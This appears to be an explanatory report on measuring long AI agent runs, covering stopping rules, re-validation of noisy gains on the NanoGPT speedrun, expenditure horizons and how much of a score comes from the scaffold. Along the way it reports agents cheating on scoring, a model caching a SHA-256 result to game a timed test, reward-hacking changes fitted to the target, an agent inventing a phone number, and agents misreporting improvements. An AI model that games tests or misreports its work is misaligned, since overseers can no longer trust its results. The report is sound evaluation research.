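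A dry spell, or a stretch without improvement, is weak evidence of how much a run can still gain. For example, two runs by the same model on the same task had both gone about a tenth of the budget without improving. The run with 65 points later gained 22.7, while the run with 91 gained 1.0. Across both benchmarks, improvement in the next step was less likely after a dry spell, but the next improvement was no smaller. Its size depended on **headroom**, the gap between the run's best score and what other runs reach on the task.

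The researchers therefore tried a rule based on headroom. It looks up how much other models' runs typically gained from a similar position and stops the run when the expected gain is too small for the time required. Using half the time budget on average, it beat the best simpler rule by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. It needs earlier runs of the same task by other models, so it suits a benchmark better than a new research problem. Nobody has tested it on live runs, where an agent might behave differently after a restart. But the replays are a good reason not to label part of a run as waste merely because the score didn't move.

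### How far to trust written reasoning

Much of a log consists of the model's own account of its work, which can be wrong. On AutoLab, for example, these agents declared themselves finished, but similar runs kept improving beyond that point. Saved files, command output and checker scores are stronger evidence. If a model writes that all the tests passed, the evaluator should find the command that ran them and read its output.

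Written reasoning is also incomplete, because the computation inside the layers doesn't appear in the text and some reasoning leaves no visible tokens. A sensible explanation in the log may therefore have had little to do with the answer. Changing the text is a better test than reading it. If a model gives the same answer after the evaluator cuts its last 5,000 tokens of reasoning, it didn't need them, however careful the reasoning looks. The running-total experiment also changed the text, by planting errors in the model's history to see how it responded.

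Reading the reasoning is still a good way to find out what to test. Gema and colleagues noticed in the models' reasoning that they seemed to misjudge a question's difficulty from its framing. They then rewrote trivial counting questions to resemble famous paradoxes. When told how much to reason, OpenAI's o3 did better on questions with more distractions, which made the paradox harder to recognize. This supports the idea that the familiar framing had misled it.

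Reading the text can also show that a good score is misleading. Li and colleagues had models write down lessons from one task and use them on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a trick it called "semantic mocking". On a task to speed up SHA-256, a standard function for fingerprinting data, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the function was no faster. An admission like this is probably more reliable than a claim of success, but an evaluator can't assume that a run without an admission was honest.

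### Reading a few runs closely

Some tasks have no checker that can score every saved state, and some runs are too expensive to repeat from a checkpoint. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for giving agents a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, and studying the logs in detail. They count Carlini's compiler as an example, even though the agents worked without internet access. People may step in when an agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

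In one experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. A benchmark would have recorded a pass. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review process, and that developing the app cost $25, while checking whether Apple had finished its review accounted for 97.5% of the $1,000 total.

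The wait was unavoidable, but most of the checks were waste by the definition above, because the app would have appeared without them. A small program could have checked the status and called the model only when the status changed. Treating the $1,000 as the cost of building the app would overstate that cost by a factor of 40.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that close reading has limits. A few runs can show that an agent can do something, but not how often it will succeed or whether it is better than another agent. Judging the work may also take an expert. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and at 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours to read 100 million. Even a careful reader therefore sees only a small part and may miss something important. It makes sense to start with the places where the score jumped or fell, where the cost rose and where the agent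 stopped, along with a few stretches chosen at random. Publishing the logs lets other people look for what the first readers missed.

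## Checking that the result is real: multi-day runs on the NanoGPT speedrun

A log can show where a run's score jumped, but the jump may come from a lucky measurement, a trick that works only on the test, or an idea the model remembered from its training data. In July 2026, METR checked for all three in six long runs on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest with two years of human results for comparison.

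### The task

Contestants compete to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the least time, using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. The model has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Contestants may change the model's design, the training schedule and the code.

Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half. One record introduced Muon, an optimizer (the rule for updating a model's parameters during training) that developers later used for the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. AI agents share the credit for four of the first 77 records, according to an earlier analysis by METR (2026). But the leaderboard lists only successful attempts, and nobody disclosed how much compute those four records took.

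The same code can take longer on one machine than on another, so contestants run the old record and their new code on the same hardware and report the difference. In one case, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contestant's machine ran the old code in 86.74 seconds and the new code in 86.22. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52 seconds saved from the official time, making the new record 85.58 seconds. The difference between the machines, 0.64 seconds, was larger than the improvement.

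### METR's six runs

METR tested six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each started from the code of record 78, which had an official time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had up to five days and a budget of $10,000 for tokens and GPU time. It could run experiments in parallel on four machines with eight H100s each, and the scaffold prompted it to continue if it stopped early. Agents could time a solution as often as they liked, but METR advised them to explore ideas with a few runs and confirm the promising ones with eight runs.

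Agents tried to cheat on early versions of the task, so METR moved the scoring into files the agents could not edit. The protected code controls the clock, checks that the model is untrained when timing starts, and calculates the loss from the model's raw predictions. This prevents an agent from reporting a false time, loading a model it trained earlier, or making up the loss.

### How noise becomes progress

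Even the weakest models made progress according to the scores recorded during the runs. METR then did a **re-validation**, which means independently measuring a claimed result again, enough times to rule out noise. It did at least 40 new runs of every solution reported as progress, and of the three best solutions from each $500 of spending. In these runs, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 showed no progress, while Opus 4.8 still showed a gain of about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds, and GPT-5.5 a gain of about 1%.

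An honest agent can produce false progress simply by keeping its best result. Suppose training time varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.4%, about a third of a second. An agent tries 16 changes, none of which has any effect, and times each one once. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the constant needed here: the best of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than the mean. The agent will therefore seem to have gained 1.77 × 0.4%, or about 0.7%. Averaging several runs of each change divides the noise by the square root of the number of runs, which reduces the false gain without removing it:

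| Runs per change | Best of 4 useless changes | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41% | 0.71% | 1.00% |
| 8 | 0.15% | 0.25% | 0.35% |
| 40 | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.16% |

The false gain grows with the number of attempts, and long runs include many attempts. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution. A larger budget allows more attempts, so noise alone can make a capability curve rise.

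The evaluator can remove this bias by choosing the winner first, then measuring it again and ignoring the measurements used to select it. After 40 new runs, a useless change will show a gain of zero on average, with a standard error of 0.06%. Some bias returns if the evaluator re-validates many solutions and again keeps the best. METR does this for its curves, but with the noise assumed here, the best of 60 useless solutions would appear to gain only about 0.15%, a tenth of what Opus 4.8 achieved.

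Repeating the measurement works for the speedrun because each training run has new random variation. A score from a fixed set of questions must be checked on new questions, because a solution that happens to suit the original ones will suit them again. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 questions the process had never used. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Comparing the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

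### Would anyone use the improvement?

A real gain can still be useless outside the test. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes from the two best models the project would accept. The gains below are METR's estimates from scores recorded during the runs.

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shortened the schedule and gave its last stage a larger share | 0.6–0.8% | accept, good |
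| Opus 4.8 | Had the model look back over less text in the last stage | 0.6% | accept, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Kept training past the planned end until the loss hit the target | 0.55% | reject, brittle |
| Opus 4.8 | Let the model look back further after the planned end | 0.1% | accept, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Fixed occasional memory failures | none | reject, no impact |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaged the output layer's weights for the final check | 0.5% | accept, good |
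| GPT-5.5 | Stopped updating part of the network just before the target | 0.5% | reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Loaded the training data faster | 0.4% | accept, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Froze some small parameters for the last 40 or so steps | 0.1–0.2% | accept, less general |
| GPT-5.5 | Trained for longer at the final learning rate | 0.1% | accept, less general |

The two brittle changes depend on the exact target. The loss fluctuates during training, so an agent can save time by stopping at the first check that reaches 3.28. This helps little when training a different model or aiming for a different loss. METR considers this a special case of reward hacking, meaning that the agent raises its score without doing what the score should measure. The maintainer was more forgiving and thought freezing parts of a network late in training was a reasonable idea that the agent had fitted too closely to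 the test.

METR puts the acceptable share of the speedup at roughly 60% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. Subtracting the brittle changes from the re-validated totals gives matching figures, with 0.95 of 1.5 points remaining for Opus 4.8 and 0.5 of 1 for GPT-5.5. Adding up the accepted rows in the table would give about 70% for both models, because the estimates made during the runs add up to more than the re-validated gains. The maintainer considered most of the acceptable changes "fiddling with knobs" and liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading best.

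Tests also overstate the usefulness of ordinary software work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) without knowing who had written them. Most of the changes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

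The models had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to the review. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share may differ for current models. Maintainers also rejected a third of the human-written changes their own projects had accepted, so one maintainer's verdict on ten changes in the NanoGPT review can give only a rough estimate of the acceptable share.

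### Did the model already know the answer?

METR's first runs started from record 12, set in November 2024, when training took about five minutes. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and added a technique from record 14. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but several of its changes closely resembled records 18, 22 and 24. METR left these runs out of its results because the models' training data probably included the later records.

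Record 78 was set in March 2026, after the training cutoff of every tested model except Opus 4.8. When METR asked the models about later records, none of them, including Opus 4.8, could name any. This is good evidence that the models did not reuse ideas from those records, but not proof, because a model may use an idea from its training data without connecting it to a particular record.

The runs start from a recent record, record 78, which already contains improvements found by agents, so fewer are left for agents to find. METR also doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic has trained models on the speedrun. Such training would make their agents look better here than on an unfamiliar problem.

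### The expenditure horizon

To judge whether a gain of 1% or 1.5% was worth the money, METR compared it with the cost of achieving the same gain through human work. An agent's **expenditure horizon** is the amount of spending at which human work would have produced the same gain as the agent. The agent is the better value only for budgets below that amount.

METR estimated the cost of human work in two ways:

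- Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours and improved the time by 9.8% in total. That is about 14.5 hours for each 1%.
- Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, and arrived at 10 hours for each 1% since January 2025. On the six records above, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's. Multiplying by 1.58 gives about 16 hours.

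At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. If an agent has gained *g* percent after spending *C* dollars, its expenditure horizon is the point where

*C* = $2,500 × *g*

For Opus 4.8, this happens at $3,300, when the agent has gained 3,300/2,500, or 1.32%. GPT-5.5's horizon is $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 have horizons of zero because they gained nothing.

These figures depend heavily on the $2,500. METR recalculated them with lower and higher costs, and the gain at each crossing follows from the formula:

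| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | Gain at that point | GPT-5.5's horizon | Gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Making human work ten times as expensive makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as large. METR expects the gain at the crossing to be more stable than the dollar figure. The gain stays almost the same between the last two rows, but it differs by a factor of 11 between the first two. The ranking of the two models also reverses in the first row. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 limit on a run, so it must rely on extending the agent's curve beyond its data.

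The true human cost could easily be higher than $2,500. One contributor estimated that they spent a further 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas over a year in which they set 18 records. This adds about 28 hours per record, compared with an average of 24 hours for the six records in METR's calculation. If other contributors spent similar extra time, the cost of a 1% gain would roughly double, and Opus 4.8's horizon would be around $7,000. METR also left out the contributors' GPU costs, but these were only about $3,000 to $4,000 per person across all their records. For most of the agents, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost.

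The horizons also include the full gains from brittle changes. If only acceptable changes counted, Opus 4.8's gain would be about 0.9% and GPT-5.5's about 0.5%. At $2,500 for each 1%, their horizons would be at most $2,250 and $1,250.

### Where the measure breaks down

METR argues that even if an agent gains more than a human for $1,000, running it ten times won't gain ten times as much, because agents find only certain kinds of improvement and further spending adds little once they have found the easy ones. The expenditure horizon depends on this pattern. If agents ever keep finding improvements as steadily as people do, the agent and human curves won't cross and the horizon will be undefined. The horizon also leaves out people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use AI.

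The method also assumes that human progress is fairly steady, as it was in METR's data. From early 2025 to April 2026, no single contribution cut the time by more than 8%. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a typical record from May 2026, when three students saved 0.6 seconds after dozens of failed experiments. In October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with one idea, which gives the model hints based on short sequences of tokens. Matching that would take about 178 successive improvements of 1%. At METR's rate of $2,500 for each 1%, they would cost about $440,000, while METR estimates that all the human work on the first 82 records cost $250,000. A steady rate may describe a typical month, but it leaves out the rare ideas that produce the largest gains.

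### Longer runs by newer models

METR's study did not include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. The AI company Prime Intellect did test them, in 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest described in its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026). Agents again train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28, but they try to use the fewest training steps, so hardware speed doesn't affect the score. Most of the improvements that work are changes to the optimizer. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access.

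Prime Intellect built re-validation into the run. To claim a record, an agent has to train its recipe eight times with seeds it can't change (numbers that fix the random choices in a training run). The average loss has to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, a margin that a recipe would clear by luck about once in a thousand claims. An agent that made 100 claims would have about a 10% chance of a lucky success. Every claim uses the same eight seeds, so a recipe could gradually come to suit them, much as Hu and Tang's instructions came to suit their test questions. Checking the final records with new seeds would rule this out.

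The starting recipe needs 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600, so there is a gap of 690 steps to close. The table shows some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, with the 24-hour percentages calculated from the steps:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Gap closed | Final steps | Gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 41% | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
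| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 36% | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 28% | 3,058 | 34% | 3.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 25% | 3,105 | 27% | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 24% | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 16% | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |

An evaluation that stopped after 24 hours would have missed half of Fable 5's progress and put Sonnet 5 slightly ahead of Kimi K3, although Kimi K3 finished far ahead. Opus 4.8 rose from tenth place to fifth after the first day. The final order is not a fair ranking either, because the runs had different lengths. Sonnet 5 ran for two days and Kimi K3 for more than three and a half, so the table doesn't show which would have been ahead with equal time.

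Much of the 24-hour ranking may also be luck. Two runs of the same model in the same scaffold typically finished about 54 steps apart after a day, while only 80 steps separated third place from tenth. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one. If 54 steps is the average difference and results follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs would be about 40 steps better than a typical run, or 6% of the gap. These records passed an eight-run check, unlike the METR gains that vanished. But they show each model's best run, so someone who starts a single run should expect a worse result.

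The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the human record of 2,600 steps comes from a claim still awaiting review. The starting recipe is on the contest's leaderboard at 3,250 steps but needed 40 more to pass Prime Intellect's stricter check. If the record also needed 40 more, the gap would be 650 steps and Fable 5 would have closed 87% of it.

### Noise inside the run

The check on records doesn't stop an agent from misreading the smaller experiments it runs between records. If the agent accepts a false success, it builds on it and compares every later idea with a score that was partly luck. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents running experiments, calls this "champion pollution". Its agents accept an improvement immediately if it is larger than two standard deviations of the noise, and repeat the experiment with a second seed if it is smaller. This rule takes little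 compute but is fairly lenient. If the second run only has to beat the old score, and that score is accurate, a useless change will pass about a quarter of the time.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the problem was in eight of Prime Intellect's runs by comparing what agents wrote about 310 experiments with the logged results. Only 16% of the results that agents called improvements had beaten the run's previous best. Yet agents built on 91% of these supposed improvements, and 60% of all follow-up experiments started from one that was not real. The agents' judgments were still somewhat informative, since only 1% of the results they called failures were real improvements.

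The more successful agents in Prime Intellect's study were better at handling noise. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent made its own measurement. These runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because GPU calculations are not exactly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute by comparing two recipes on the same seed.

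Stronger models also repeated borderline experiments on three seeds and went on to all eight only when the result looked promising enough. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an 85.5-hour run in which Kimi K3 wrote its own function for running tests and used it for about ninety quick experiments and 19 validated records. It later removed two changes that had helped set an earlier record, because a new change had made them useless. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one seed, or after a crash they had caused. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

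## Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Later that year, OpenAI's launch announcement for its next major model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9%. But the two scores came from different scaffolds. In the benchmark's standard scaffold, which was used for Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. To find out how much of the 92-point rise came from the model, an evaluator would have to test both models in both scaffolds.

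### Every model in every scaffold

A **crossed design** runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, with the same compute and several runs of each combination. Here are made-up scores for two models and two scaffolds, one plain and one tuned for the tasks:

| | Plain scaffold | Tuned scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 60 |
| New model | 50 | 58 |

A company that tested only the old model in the plain scaffold and the new model in the tuned one would report a gain of 18 points, from 40 to 58. If we change the model first, it adds 10 points (from 40 to 50) and the scaffold then adds 8 (from 50 to 58). If we change the scaffold first, it adds 20 points (from 40 to 60) and the new model then loses 2 (from 60 to 58). Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average the two results, which gives the model 4 points and the scaffold 14. Economists call this average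 the Shapley value.

The average doesn't show that the new model is better in one scaffold and slightly worse in the other. The **interaction** measures how much the scaffold's benefit depends on the model. Here the tuned scaffold adds 20 points to the old model's score and 8 to the new one's, so the interaction is −12. Perhaps the new model already does unprompted what the tuned scaffold makes the old one do. An evaluator should publish all four scores, because the average improvement of 4 points doesn't match the difference between the models in either scaffold.

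The old model's score in the tuned scaffold is the one most likely to be missing, because few people want to pay to rerun an old model. Without that score, only the first order can be calculated, and the model gets credit for 10 points instead of 4.

Repeated runs matter more here than for a single score. Suppose there are 100 tasks and each run has a 50% chance of success, the rate at which luck affects scores most. With one run per task, each score has a standard error of 5 points, and so does each averaged contribution. The interaction combines all four scores and has a standard error of 10, so a result of −12 could easily be luck. With five runs per task, the standard errors fall to 2.2 and 4.5. That is enough to distinguish the scaffold's 14-point contribution from luck, but not the model's 4-point contribution.

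Running each model in each scaffold gets expensive when runs are very long. At $10,000 a run, the limit in METR's speedrun study, five runs of each combination of two models and two scaffolds would cost $200,000 for a single task. Shorter tasks cost less, but they never fill the context, so they may miss large and important differences in how scaffolds handle a context that fills up.

### Matching the compute

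The tuned scaffold might score higher because it uses more tokens. Suppose the new model scores 50 in the plain scaffold and 58 in the tuned one, but scores 55 in the plain scaffold when it gets as many tokens as the tuned one uses. Then 5 of the 8 points came from the extra compute, and the scaffold added the other 3.

The old model needs the same test. If it scores 44 in the plain scaffold with the extra tokens, the four scores at equal compute are 44, 55, 60 and 58. If we count compute first, the original 18 points divide into 4 for compute, 4.5 for the model and 9.5 for the scaffold.

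Giving the plain scaffold a larger token budget makes the comparison fair only if the model uses the extra tokens productively. Models often stop early or repeat themselves, and a plain scaffold may not prevent this. If the new model scores 50 in the plain scaffold however many tokens it is allowed, all 8 points should be credited to the new scaffold, even though it uses more tokens, because helping a model use more compute is part of a scaffold's purpose. A capability curve for each scaffold shows whether the plain scaffold's score levels off in this way, as long as the token counts include any subagents.

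### Do the companies' own scaffolds do better?

Anthropic and OpenAI have worked hard on Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds they sell with their models. METR instead measures most time horizons in two general scaffolds. One is the simple ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Skeptics have asked whether using these general scaffolds makes models look less capable than they are.

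In February 2026, METR compared the scaffolds Claude Code and ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex and Triframe on GPT-5. It then randomly resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

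Token budgets were equal within each comparison, at 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Because Opus 4.5's curve in Claude Code had not clearly flattened, METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens. The estimated time horizon barely changed, so a shortage of tokens is an unlikely explanation.

METR's logs suggest another explanation. Codex and Claude Code mostly serve people who check in on the work, and nobody did so in these runs. GPT-5 in Codex would end a run by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, it sometimes used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the answers.

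The test has some limitations. METR's versions of the two products were "rough around the edges", and a prompt not to give up early might have improved the results. METR also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version that OpenAI made for Codex, though it doubts that GPT-5-Codex would have more than doubled the time horizon. Time horizon estimates have wide margins of error, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage. METR did not run each model in both products, so the test doesn't show how GPT-5 would do in Claude Code.

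In *AGENCYBENCH*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) did test the same models in different scaffolds, and got a very different result for Opus 4.5. They ran six models in a scaffold they built and in Anthropic's and OpenAI's toolkits for building agents. The scores are the average percentage of requirements met on ten projects, such as writing a game or researching a company.

| Model | Researchers' scaffold | Anthropic's toolkit | OpenAI's toolkit |
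|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's toolkit, where it beat GPT-5.2 by 18 points. In OpenAI's toolkit, it lost to GPT-5.2 by 12 points. The two models' average scores across all three scaffolds were almost the same, at 56.4 and 56.5.

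Li and colleagues describe this as a native advantage, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's toolkit, and with ten projects that could easily be noise. Anthropic's toolkit also helped MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, which come from other companies, so it may simply be a good scaffold for some models. The comparison also gives no margins of error and doesn't equalize the number of tokens used.

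Anthropic's scaffolding helped Opus 4.5 a lot in AgencyBench but not at all in METR's test. The tasks and competing scaffolds were different, but the simulated user in AgencyBench may also explain the gap. There, another model plays the user and tells the agent which requirements it has missed, which is much closer to how people use Claude Code. Neither study tested this explanation, but an evaluator could do so by running the same tasks with the simulated user switched off.

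### A crossed test on GAIA

The most careful crossed comparison so far covers much shorter tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark whose questions involve searching the web, reading files and calculating. Each pairing of model and scaffold had three attempts at each question, and Starace published the hypotheses before collecting the data.

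The first scaffold is ReAct. In the second, one copy of the model plans, another acts, and a third either accepts the answer or sends it back. In the last, one copy writes a plan and a fresh copy carries it out. The table shows the percentage correct on the 86 harder questions. These percentages are calculated from the study's counts and exclude attempts that a software fault cut short.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
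|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

Changing the scaffold changed Opus 4.7's score by 28 points. An evaluator using ReAct would put it about 20 points behind GPT-5.5, while one using the second scaffold would put it 6 points ahead.

The software fault makes both findings less certain. It affected only Anthropic's models, and ended 43 of Opus 4.7's 258 attempts in the second scaffold and 53 in the third, but none in ReAct. If we count those attempts as failures, the 28-point difference shrinks to 14 and GPT-5.5 is ahead in every scaffold. If we leave them out, we may overstate Opus 4.7's performance, because the fault arose when fetching web pages and probably occurred more often on questions that needed many of them. The true difference is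 probably between 14 and 28 points.

ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor, so some of the 28 points may come from the tools. Only the other two scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus 4.7's scores with them were a point apart. The choice between those two mattered more for Haiku 4.5, which scored 26 points higher with the rater, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 11 points higher without it.

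Starace did not match token use across the three scaffolds, but this probably doesn't explain why ReAct did worse. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and 4,800 output tokens per attempt, while the other two scaffolds averaged six to nine calls and about 3,000 tokens.

Before the study, Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. This held for the three Anthropic models on the easier questions, where the difference between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively, so the gap was no smaller for the strongest model. Strong models may still benefit from a scaffold on hard work even if they don't need one for easy work.

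These numbers may not apply to long runs, because the attempts took about two minutes on average and the models ran with reasoning mode off to save money.

### ARC-AGI-3: better scaffolds that spend more, and one that spends less

On ARC-AGI-3, a score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it takes compared with people. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games in four scaffolds, all built on Codex:

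- The **general** scaffold tells the agent to keep working until it has finished.
- **Stop and report** changes one instruction, so that the agent stops and reports when it is unsure. A script then reminds it of the goal and tells it to go on.
- **Scripted restart** also has the script restart a level after a lost game, instead of leaving this to the agent.
- The **specialized** scaffold manages restarts too, sorts the agent's observations by level and attempt, and makes it keep a written description of how the game works.

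None of them gives the agent any extra facts about the games. The table shows the average score, with the tokens used in brackets. The token counts weight output at 1, new input at 1/6 and cached input at 1/60, roughly in line with prices.

| Model and reasoning effort | General | Stop and report | Scripted restart | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4M) | 34.9 (14.2M) | 45.9 (42.2M) | 53.2 (64.1M) |
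| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1M) | 52.4 (20.2M) | 61.4 (45.5M) | 71.1 (63.6M) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3M) | 77.3 (16.6M) | 84.6 (18.4M) | 92.2 (27.0M) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 (15.3M) | 91.0 (18.0M) | 93.3 (18.9M) | 97.9 (26.3M) |

In every row, the scaffolds with higher scores also used more tokens. In the two extra-high rows, the score rises by 42 points from GPT-5.5 in the general scaffold to Sol in the specialized one. The model and the scaffold each account for about 21 of those points, whichever is changed first. In the general scaffold, Sol used almost exactly as many tokens as GPT-5.5, so the model's share holds at equal compute. But the specialized scaffold used four times as many tokens as the general one with GPT-5.5, and 1.7 times as many with Sol, so its share includes whatever the extra tokens would have added without it.

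Raising GPT-5.5's effort from high to extra high in the general scaffold added 23 points and used 7 million more tokens. Keeping the effort at high and switching to the specialized scaffold added 26 points and used 55 million more. Raising the effort therefore produced most of the specialized scaffold's gain with about an eighth of the extra tokens.

Rodionov points out that the causation may also run the other way, because an agent that reaches a new level keeps playing and so uses more tokens. The study doesn't separate the two effects. Separating them would require running the general scaffold with as many tokens as the specialized scaffold used, which could mean prompting the agent to replay or recheck games it would otherwise have left.

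Even Rodionov's general scaffold gives the model substantial help, since it lets the agent write and run programs. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the standard scaffold of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark. That score comes from games ARC Prize keeps off the internet, so it isn't directly comparable with the 27.6 and 50.5 above.

The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, with no tools for running code. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces Sol's low score to the scaffold's handling of memory. After each action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning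 and used compaction instead of dropping messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize now also tests models in an adapted scaffold that uses such features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both sets of results for each level of reasoning effort, including these, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

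| Reasoning effort | Score in standard scaffold | Score in adapted scaffold | Cost in standard scaffold | Cost in adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Extra compute can't explain this difference, because the better scaffold also used fewer tokens. Where both scaffolds solved a game at the same effort, the adapted one used 49% fewer. An agent that remembers what it has worked out doesn't need to spend tokens working it out again.

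Astra scored 55 points more than Sol in the standard scaffold, and the adapted scaffold added another 37. Sol's score in the adapted scaffold on the same games is missing, but if the new settings added 25 points, as they did on the public games, Sol would score about 33%. The model's contribution, averaged over both scaffolds, would then be about 61 points, and the scaffold's, averaged over both models, would be about 31. Astra was therefore a much better player than Sol, but on this estimate about a third of the headline gain came from the adapted scaffold, which let it remember.

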